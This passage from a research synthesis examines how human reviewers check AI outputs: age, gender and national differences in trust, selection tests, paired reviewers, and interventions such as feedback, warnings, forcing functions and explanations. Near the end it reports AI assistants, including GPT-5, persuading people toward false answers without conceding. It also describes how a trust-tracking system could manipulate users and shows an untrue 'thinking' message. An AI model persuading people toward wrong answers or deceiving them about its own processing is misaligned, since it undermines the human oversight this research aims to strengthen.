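Familiarity probably explains much of the age gap, but perhaps not all of it. *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 400 people about their confidence in AI for simple decisions, complex decisions and recalling information. It analysed age, gender and familiarity together using Wilks' lambda, which is 1 when a factor makes no difference and falls towards 0 as the factor makes more difference. Wilks' lambda was 0.806 for familiarity, 0.925 for age and 0.983 for gender.

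The same paper used machine learning to predict who trusted AI more than humans, and again found that familiarity was the most important factor (32.4%), followed closely by age (30.0%). That ranking deserves little weight because the model classified people with 98.3% accuracy from a handful of survey answers. Such accuracy is improbably high for predicting an attitude and suggests a flaw in the data or the analysis.

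Age seems to matter more for some tasks than others. Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, surveyed 335 people and found older participants more sceptical of AI, especially in healthcare. The link between age and confidence in AI's memory was statistically significant but weak (0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1). This paper is not independent support for the other survey, because the two share several authors, similar questions and the same ethics approval number, and may also share participants. Both used convenience samples.

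There is less evidence on what people of different ages do with AI answers. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of employees under 35 reported careless or inappropriate use of AI at work, compared with half or fewer of older employees. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI, but age accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The measure counts people who did so even "rarely", and it combines relying on unchecked output with other behaviour, such as hiding AI use or uploading company data. Younger employees may also be more willing to admit to such use.

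The experiments described earlier give mixed results on age. The AI label led Greek teachers, mainly the younger ones, to correct harsh grades less, but age did not predict which Danish physicians ignored an AI test result. These results are some reason to watch for over-reliance among younger reviewers, but not enough to assume it.

### Gender

Gillespie and colleagues found no meaningful difference between men and women on any of their main measures, including trust, acceptance and use of AI at work. In a sample of more than 48,000, even a small difference would have been easy to detect.

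A designer can reasonably ignore gender differences, although smaller surveys sometimes find them. Alruwaili and colleagues found that gender only just reached statistical significance. When they looked at each task separately, men and women differed on simple decisions but not on complex decisions or recall. They also acknowledge that nobody had tested whether their questions worked the same way for both sexes. Alasmari and colleagues found smaller differences for gender than for age or familiarity, and note that earlier studies conflict. Gender did not predict which Danish physicians ignored the AI result.

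### Running one review in several countries

National figures are most useful for planning how to introduce a system. In Japan, 31% of employees are willing to trust AI at work, compared with 81% in India and Nigeria. A company opening a review team in Tokyo can expect more questions about how well the system works, while one in Bangalore may hear fewer objections than it should. It makes sense to give both teams the same material on the system's accuracy and typical mistakes. This takes little effort and also serves the nearly one in three Japanese employees who are willing to trust AI and the one in five Indian employees who aren't.

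Setting someone's workload, checks or role by their nationality or age would be stereotyping. Examples include auditing an Indian reviewer more often than a Finnish one, or assuming that a 60-year-old will reject good outputs. Group averages are a poor guide to individuals, and they are even more weakly linked to how often reviewers accept errors. Treating people differently on these grounds may also be illegal.

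Planted errors are a better way to compare offices. Each office needs errors of the same kinds and difficulty, in the language its reviewers work in, along with outputs known to be right. If one office misses more errors, culture is only one possible cause. The AI may make subtler mistakes in that language, or the reviewers may have more cases. Their training may also differ. In organisations that use AI, about 70% of employees in emerging economies said their employer offered training in its responsible use, compared with just over half in advanced economies. An employer can fix all of these problems more easily than it can change a culture.

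Comparing trust questionnaire scores across countries requires care. If the average score is 3.9 in Shanghai and 3.3 in Chicago, the gap may reflect different attitudes, different readings of the questions, or both. It is safer to compare each office's scores with its own earlier ones, because the same people are answering the same questions in the same language.

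## Choosing and combining reviewers

Trust, personality and experience each predict only weakly which AI outputs a reviewer will accept. A weak predictor may still be worth using if it is cheap to measure and there are many applicants, so an employer needs to know how many missed errors selecting reviewers with it would prevent.

### How much selection can gain

Personnel psychologists estimate the benefit of a selection test with a short formula:

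expected gain in standard deviations = validity × average standard score of the people chosen

Validity is the correlation between people's test scores and their later performance. If an employer hires the half of applicants with the highest test scores, their scores will average 0.80 standard deviations above the average applicant's. With a validity of 0.25, their performance would average 0.20 standard deviations (0.25 × 0.80) above what the average applicant's would be.

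If applicants would miss 30% of AI errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the chosen half would miss about 27%. The table shows the same calculation for other validities and a stricter cutoff.

| Validity | Average miss rate, best half chosen | Average miss rate, best tenth chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 23% |
| 0.33 | 26% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 24% | 17% |

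The first row uses the average correlation between trust in automation and reliance on it. At that validity, choosing one applicant in ten lowers the miss rate by only four points, and few employers have ten applicants for each reviewing job. The gain also depends on how much people's miss rates differ. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 15, choosing the better half with a validity of 0.25 would prevent only one miss per 100 errors.

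### A questionnaire, an ability test or a trial of the work

Research on hiring gives typical validities for common selection methods, meaning the correlations between people's scores and their job performance. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, and those people are more alike than the applicants were. This usually lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had adjusted too much. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists their figures beside the standard ones from 1998. The last column shows how much validity varies around its average.

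| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

*Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, published by SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor. Not all specialists accept the lower figure for general ability. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* also recommends that employers consider the variation in validity as well as the average. If validities follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie between 0.21 and 0.45 for work samples, and between 0.13 and 0.49 for ability tests. A work sample is therefore less likely than an ability test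 to be nearly useless in a particular job.

These figures concern job performance in general, and catching AI errors is a narrower skill. A general ability test should help mainly when reviewers can find the mistake by reasoning alone. An attitude questionnaire has the lowest validity of the three and is the easiest to fake.

In a work trial, applicants review some of the system's past outputs, including some with known errors. This tests both subject knowledge and reasoning, and it measures missed errors separately from correct outputs flagged as wrong. The airport study of planted threats suggests that choosing reviewers by such scores could reduce missed errors. By its figures, the half of the screeners who scored best on planted threats would miss about 16% of the items in covert tests, compared with 21% for all screeners. But those scores came from more than 1,600 planted threats per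 screener, too many for a job trial.

A short trial is more reliable when applicants differ a lot. If their true miss rates have a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 30%, a trial with 20 errors would have a reliability of about 0.7, compared with the 0.27 calculated for the airport. Miss rates probably vary more among untested applicants than within a trained team, so a trial may be more useful for hiring than for ranking existing staff.

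Swaroop and colleagues found that over-reliance persisted within a session, which is another argument for trials. They also found that people who did not over-rely were more accurate with the AI than the AI alone or people working without it, while over-reliers were not. Some of that difference is automatic, because people who accept fewer bad recommendations make fewer errors. The result still suggests that some reviewers can add something to a good AI system while others add nothing.

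Applicants can't fake skill in a trial as they can fake an attitude, but they can try unusually hard because a job depends on it. They may therefore check better in the trial than they would in routine work. An employer can reduce this problem by running the trial at the normal pace of work and by continuing to plant errors during a probation period.

### Fairness and employment law

A test can treat everyone alike and still exclude one group more than another. Under US law, this is disparate impact if the excluded group is protected, for example by sex, ethnicity or national origin. Employers have had to show that such a test is related to the job and necessary for the business. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have been the framework for checking this since 1978. Their rule of thumb is that each group's pass rate should be at least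 four fifths of the highest group's rate.

A questionnaire about AI could easily break that rule. In the 47-country survey described earlier, 57% of people in emerging economies and 39% in advanced economies were willing to trust AI. If an employer rejected everyone who was willing, 43% of the first group and 61% of the second would pass, a ratio of 0.70. Applicants in one city won't match these averages, but the example shows how selecting people by their attitudes to AI can also select them by national origin. An employer would struggle to defend a test with a validity of 0.15.

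Stronger evidence supports general ability tests, but in the United States they often produce large gaps in average scores between ethnic groups. Because estimates of their validity have been revised downward, an employer loses less by using something else. A work trial is easier to justify because applicants do the job itself, though the employer may still need to adjust it, for example by giving more time to an applicant who uses a screen reader.

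The US rules were changing in 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the final rule was projected for November 2026 and was to take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department has gone further, arguing that guidelines on disparate-impact liability are unconstitutional and that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related". Former EEOC leaders reply that Supreme Court decisions still support disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring how their tests affect different groups. EU and UK law have comparable rules against indirect discrimination.

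### Why choosing only sceptics can fail

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were more negative about AI missed fewer errors. An employer might therefore want a team of sceptics, but the benefit depends on how many false flags they add. *EduPanel* (2026) gives realistic starting figures. Experts who checked the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.13.

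Suppose an employer replaces them with sceptics who have the same sensitivity but flag more readily, and so catch 70% of the errors. In the standard model, they would also flag 27% of the correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

| | Experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, if 5% of outputs are wrong | 22 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| False flags, if 5% are wrong | 95 | 259 |
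| Errors caught, if 20% are wrong | 88 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| False flags, if 20% are wrong | 80 | 218 |

When 5% of outputs are wrong, the sceptics catch 13 more errors but raise 164 more false flags, or nearly 13 for each extra error caught. They are the better choice only if a missed error is at least 13 times as bad as a false flag. When 20% are wrong, they raise fewer than three extra false flags for each extra error caught. A team of sceptics that suits a new, unreliable system could therefore become a poor choice once the system improves.

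An employer that only wants more flagging can ask its existing reviewers to flag more readily. When hiring, it makes more sense to rank applicants by the total harm their misses and false flags in the trial would cause, adjusted to the error rate they will meet at work.

### What a second reviewer adds

An employer can have two people check each output instead of looking for a better reviewer. If each person misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both. This is the usual argument for double-checking, but it fails when the two people tend to miss the same errors.

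To include that tendency, give each reviewer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If p is the miss rate, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p), and

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.4, both reviewers miss 17.4% of errors (0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21). That is nearly twice the 9% for independent reviewers, but adding a second reviewer still reduces misses much more than choosing the better half of the applicants would. It also takes twice as many hours. These figures count an error as caught if either reviewer flags it, and under that rule two reviewers who each flag 10% of correct outputs would together flag up to 20% of them.

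Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never meet, because both may find the same errors hard. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all errors, and both miss the same 13%, which is a correlation of about 0.19.

### When both reviewers see the same AI output

Showing two reviewers the same AI output can make their errors more correlated, because it can mislead both in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private. Reviewers who work separately may therefore still not be independent. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same AI labels may overstate the quality of their work. They cite earlier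 research in which the errors that remained after people reviewed machine labels were more systematic than the errors people made when labeling on their own.

An experiment with medical novices suggests the opposite. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had trainees at a Chinese hospital judge whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. While they worked, some saw predictions from an AI that was right about 25 of the scans. The researchers then simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote.

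| | No AI | AI during diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Committee accuracy | 70.5% | 82.6% |
| Committee accuracy if errors were independent | 75.6% | 84.9% |

The committees with AI came closer to the accuracy of independent judges. The novices had all attended the same one-hour lecture, so without AI they may have shared misunderstandings, some of which the AI's predictions could correct. The novices also rejected about two thirds of the AI's wrong predictions. However, individual novices caught a smaller share of the cancers with AI, about 71% compared with 79% without it.

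This result is only partly reassuring for reviewers, because it covers all 30 scans and a review exists to catch the AI's mistakes. People's errors could be less alike overall but more alike on the scans the AI got wrong, and five wrong predictions are too few to tell.

The form of the AI's help may also matter. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) pooled the diagnoses of British family doctors into simulated groups of three to nine. Choosing a group's most common diagnosis was more accurate than relying on the average doctor, and it worked best when every doctor had first seen a computer's list of possible diagnoses. A list may lead people to consider more options than a single answer, which can encourage them to stop looking. Following the most senior doctor in the group generally lowered accuracy,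 which is another reason not to choose reviewers by years of service.

### Keeping the judgements separate

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer from reviewers. *Beyond AI advice* tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they don't, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

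The procedure did better because it adopted more of the AI's correct answers. When a correct AI disagreed with the first person, the tiebreaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. But when a wrong AI disagreed with the first person, the tiebreaker disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time, while people who received its advice rejected it 80% of the time. The tiebreakers had never seen the AI's answer, so they must have found the same cases misleading.

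The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than giving advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. That would no longer be true if mistakes on cases the AI got wrong did about three times as much harm as mistakes on cases it got right. An employer worried mainly about rare but disastrous AI errors shouldn't assume that separate judgements will catch more of them.

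The choice of tiebreaker made a large difference. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the procedure beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill, but with a low performer it did slightly worse than AI advice. Since most cases never reach the tiebreaker, an employer can be much stricter in choosing tiebreakers than first reviewers.

People are still useful alongside an AI because many of their errors differ from its own. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a language model had left it out. An AI can also serve as an independent second reader. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* compared this arrangement with two human readers on records of 275,900 mammograms. Pairing a person with the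 AI performed at least as well, within the study's margins, and reduced the workload by 30% to 44.8%.

### What happens when people check in pairs

In a visual search experiment, partners' misses were nearly independent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find the letter E in blurred images that imitated mammograms. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71% between them, but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Estimated from the averages, the correlation between partners' misses was only about 0.07. The task had no AI suggestions, which could have steered both partners the same way.

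Radiologists who could see an earlier reading were much less independent. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four second readers mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. Across 1,760 readings, the first readers missed 52 cancers. The second readers found 20 of these but dismissed 13 that the AI had correctly marked, a net gain of seven. They were better at removing false alarms, correcting 193 of 394 while adding 55. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the first reader's misses and those in the final decision. Some of this correlation comes from cancers that are hard for anyone to see, so the earlier marks don't explain all of it.

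The second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong reading from the AI as one from a colleague, mainly because they removed the AI's false alarms. Some of these, such as harmless calcium deposits, may have been easy to recognise. The second readers also corrected errors more often when they were told who had read the scan first, in 19.1% of cases rather than 13.6%.

Pairs can also fail because each person relies on the other. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of checking an automated system each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together they did no better than one person. This drop in effort, known as social loafing, disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance, and the pairs then did better than individuals.

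A second reviewer may add nothing if both reviewers make slightly less effort in a pair and tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors alone but 25% fewer in a pair, each one's rate falls to 52.5%. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, together they catch about 67%, slightly less than either would alone. Cymek found no loss of effort in pairs who couldn't see each other's marks, and suggests that people loaf more when they have other tasks to do at the same time. Most reviewers have other tasks, so they need individual results from planted errors as well as a score for the pair.

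### Mixing trusting and sceptical reviewers

None of these experiments paired reviewers by attitude, and the theory gives little reason to expect much benefit from pairing a sceptic with someone who trusts AI. Their opinions may not be independent. Suppose both find the same outputs suspicious and differ only in how much suspicion they need before flagging one. The sceptic then catches every error the trusting reviewer catches. If the sceptic misses 20% of errors and the trusting reviewer misses 40%, the pair still misses 20%, the same as the sceptic alone.

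The correlation between their misses would be about 0.61, compared with 1 for two such reviewers with the same threshold. Mixing attitudes can therefore lower the correlation without catching any additional errors. A pair does better than its more sceptical member only if the other member notices things the sceptic doesn't. This is more likely with a pharmacist and a data specialist than with two people who have the same training but differ in how much they trust AI.

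An employer can test a pair of reviewers directly by giving both the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 30, and 17 of those are the same, the second reviewer catches 13 errors that the first missed. If 28 are the same, the second catches only two, and one of the reviewers would be more useful paired with somebody else.

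## Changing the review so that it depends less on who reviews

An employer who can't find enough good reviewers, or pay for a second one on every case, can change the review itself. The employer can tell reviewers afterwards which decisions were wrong, require them to think before they accept an answer, or have the AI show them more, less or different information. Most of these changes reduce either over-reliance on the AI or unwarranted rejection of its answers. Some make the other error more common, and a few are most effective for reviewers who had little need of them.

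### Showing reviewers the right answers

People can learn how far to rely on an AI if they find out when it was wrong. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones et al., 2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, usually an AI, and answered each one again. The assistant argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded who changed their answer.

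In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the assistant persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students never saw the correct answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

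The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. This time the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
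| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded nearly half the students. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

Feedback can also make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Of the students who had learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable, 67% followed it into its first mistake, compared with 38% of students who had the same assistant and no feedback. The feedback taught students how reliable the assistant had been, but not how to recognise a wrong answer. In Lee and See's terms, it improved calibration but not specificity. Feedback about a system that is right 95% of the time will mostly be reassuring, so it could lead reviewers to accept more of the remaining errors.

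In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online received advice from an AI or from another participant, with feedback. The AI persuaded them in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, before either had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people learn of its errors. If so, a reviewer who never learns of its errors has little reason to become more careful.

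Across the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give way, a small difference compared with the effect of feedback. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more correct first answers but were no harder to persuade. None of the students earned anything for being right, so they may have given way more easily than people would at work.

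Most workplaces can't confirm every answer, but they can tell reviewers afterward which errors were planted and audit a sample of accepted outputs. Reporting the results by type of case would help reviewers learn where the system fails as well as how often. Feedback may do less to reduce under-reliance, which persisted among the fact-checkers described earlier even though they received feedback.

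### Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants classified images of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested a label for each of the first 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

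In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or that 80% were correct, or neither. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
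|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning cut errors by more than a third in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, while the AI was on. Stating the error rate appeared to work better than stating the accuracy rate, but the difference was not significant.

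The last row shows that the AI made people less accurate at a task they could do alone. In the third experiment, people with the AI made mistakes on about 6% of all 60 images, with or without the warning, compared with 3% for people who worked without the AI.

Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was turned off. In the third experiment, the unwarned group made significantly more errors at that stage than people who had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this lasting effect of the warning is plausible but not established.

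The warning may have had a weak effect partly because participants already knew that the AI made errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of each group said they had noticed errors, and both groups estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had also read that their adviser "may not always be correct". Longer training might have a larger effect, but the West Point results can't show that it does because the cadets were a selected group.

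The warnings didn't make people reject more correct labels, but this is only mildly reassuring because those labels were obviously right. On a difficult scan, a warned doctor might well reject more good advice. People who trusted medical AI more repeated more of the AI's errors, so they have the most to gain from warnings, but Vicente and Matute didn't test whether warnings work better on some people than on others.

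### Making reviewers think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people can't accept an AI's answer straight away. They may have to give their own judgement first, wait, or ask to see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but people with a high need for cognition benefited more. A pause doesn't make reviewers want to think, so an employer who introduces one may widen the gap between the best and worst reviewers.

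Later tests have had mixed results. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first reduced over-reliance under time pressure. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373) in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

The kind of thinking a review requires also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* compared several exercises for people writing with AI help. Examining the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced over-reliance without adding mental effort. It worked better than asking "what if" questions or doing both, even though participants described the "what if" exercise as more helpful. Reviewers' preferences are therefore an unreliable way to choose between designs.

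Judging first makes reviewers look at the evidence, so it should help more with weak automation bias than with strong automation bias. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, and so did the pathologists who then switched from correct estimates to wrong ones. Committing to an answer might also make people defend it against a better one, which would do the most harm when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer.

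A ten-second wait on each of 50 outputs a day adds about eight minutes, while judging every case before seeing the AI's output takes far longer. An employer could require reviewers to judge first only in high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest.

The effort each decision takes also matters. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type a correction led people to flag fewer errors. A form that asks reviewers to note the passage supporting an output before they can accept it would shift the effort to accepting.

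### Adding explanations

An explanation is meant to let the reviewer check how the AI reached its answer, but whether it does depends on how easy the checking is. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link to the right sentence in a contract lets a reviewer confirm a date in seconds, but a chart of the factors behind a credit score doesn't show whether the score is right. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

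Explanations may even do harm. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI gave an answer too, which was wrong half the time by design. About half of the participants also saw which features had influenced the AI's answer. On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

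People who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. The researchers split this relationship into three parts. Each figure below is the change, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived transparency.

| Part of the relationship | Change in harmful switches |
|---|---|
| People who find the AI transparent think it more competent | +0.21 |
| They hold it more responsible for the outcome | +0.22 |
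| Remaining direct link | −0.26 |
| Total | +0.17 |

The total for helpful switches was also 0.17. People who found the AI transparent therefore tended to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, which looks like a change in criterion rather than sensitivity.

This is weak evidence against explanations, because the experiment assigned explanations at random but not the feeling of transparency, which participants reported after the task. Receiving explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful switches, which could easily be chance with 200 people. Explanations raised perceived transparency by about 0.38 standard deviations, so through that feeling they would raise harmful switches by less than 0.07 standard deviations (0.38 × 0.17). The result is a good reason not to rely on explanations as a safeguard, but little reason to remove them.

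When an AI argues its case, it gives a more powerful kind of explanation. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some students only the AI's answer, instead of a conversation with it. The table shows how often students without feedback switched to the AI's answer in the first four rounds after confidently choosing the other one.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 25% | 32% |
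| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Students who saw a bare answer mostly ignored it and couldn't tell good answers from bad. Conversation helped students tell them apart, but it also led them to accept more wrong answers. Conversation therefore suits reviewers who reject too much but is risky for those who accept too much.

Reviewers also can't count on the AI to back down when they challenge it. When arguing for something false, the older model in these experiments, GPT-4.5, sometimes conceded, mostly to people who disagreed with it. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though both models had been instructed to persuade.

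### Helping reviewers accept right answers

Other changes aim to reduce algorithm aversion. In a 2018 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

A tight limit on adjustments also limits the harm a reviewer can do. Suppose a model predicts exam scores out of 100 and reviewers may move each prediction by up to five points. A reviewer who distrusts a good prediction can make it at most five points worse. But a reviewer who notices that a prediction is 40 points too low can raise it by only five. The method suits systems that make frequent, small errors. Where errors are rare and large, reviewers also need a way to reject the output.

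*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, so about 59% of people who received an intervention were more accepting of algorithms than the average person who didn't. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, or about 71% by the same comparison. The most promising of these changes were telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

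Success for these methods means more acceptance. A reviewer who hears that colleagues like a system learns nothing about the case on the screen, and so will probably accept more wrong outputs too. Hearing this could help a group such as the Danish physicians who ignored a useful AI test, but it would make the review worse in a team that already accepts nearly everything.

### Adapting what the AI shows to the reviewer

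If some reviewers need encouragement to rely on the AI and others need reasons to doubt it, the system could give each what they need. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

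That rating predicted what doctors did on the next problem. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations can't be compared with the average of 0.15 given earlier, because they are between averages at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between people and cases.

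When trust was below 5, the adaptive system added reasons why its answer might be right, and when trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. In one experiment, a real language model followed this rule on the science questions.

| | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was above 8 | 56% | 42% |
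| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Showing supporting explanations on every problem worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays on the science questions. A forced ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was thinking made no difference when trust was low.

The gains are large but uncertain, since each group had only 20 or 30 people. The comparison is also flawed because the system's behaviour affects later trust, so the people who reach low or high trust with adaptation may differ from those who reach it without adaptation. And participants learned the right answer after every problem, which few reviewers do.

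A working system would also need to know how much each reviewer trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate this from the history of answers, and all did poorly. The F1 score, which combines the share of detected moments that were real with the share of real moments that were detected, never exceeded 0.5 for low or high trust. For now, a system would have to keep asking reviewers, who may tire of answering or give the answer they think their employer wants.

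Trust is also an imperfect guide to who needs help. High trust may be justified when the AI is far more accurate than the reviewer, and counter-arguments could then lead the reviewer to reject good answers. A better rule would take into account the AI's record on that type of case.

A system that tracks trust could also manipulate people. The rule above already gives users who doubt the AI arguments for its answer, whether or not that answer is right. A vendor that wanted its product to look successful could keep that half of the rule and drop the other. Deception is also easy to add, and the "thinking" message was already untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose such uses and recommend telling users that the system models their trust. An employer could also set the rule instead of leaving it to the vendor, and record what each reviewer saw.

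Another approach adapts to a stable trait, need for cognition, so the system doesn't need to track changes in trust. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recorded how 142 people chose exercises for others while receiving four kinds of AI help at random. These included an explanation without a recommendation, and help only on request. An algorithm then learned from these records which kind of help led to the most accurate decisions, given the person's need for cognition, the AI's uncertainty and other conditions.

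In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the resulting system improved accuracy both for people high in need for cognition and for people low in it. It is one of the few changes that help people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the records, these people also seldom asked for help when it came only on request, so hiding the AI's answer behind a button may keep good advice from them as well as bad. Teaching people to do the task better was harder. A version of the system designed for learning did better than the accuracy version only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

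### Matching changes to reviewers and errors

A designer can test a team with planted errors and outputs known to be right, see which mistake the team makes more often, and then choose from the table. "Untested" means none of these studies tested that combination. The trust column is mostly empty because few of the studies compared trusting people with sceptics.

| Change | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | High or low need for cognition | High or low trust in AI |
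|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each case | Fewer with a poor system, perhaps more with a good one | Mixed results | Untested | Untested |
| Warning | Fewer in two of three experiments | No change on an easy task | Untested | Untested |
| Judging first or pausing | Usually fewer | Possibly more | Helps high scorers most | Pauses help when trust is high |
| Explanations for everyone | Fewer if checking is easy, otherwise no clear change | Mixed results | Untested | Less useful than explanations matched to trust |
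| Conversation instead of a bare answer | More | Fewer | Untested | Untested |
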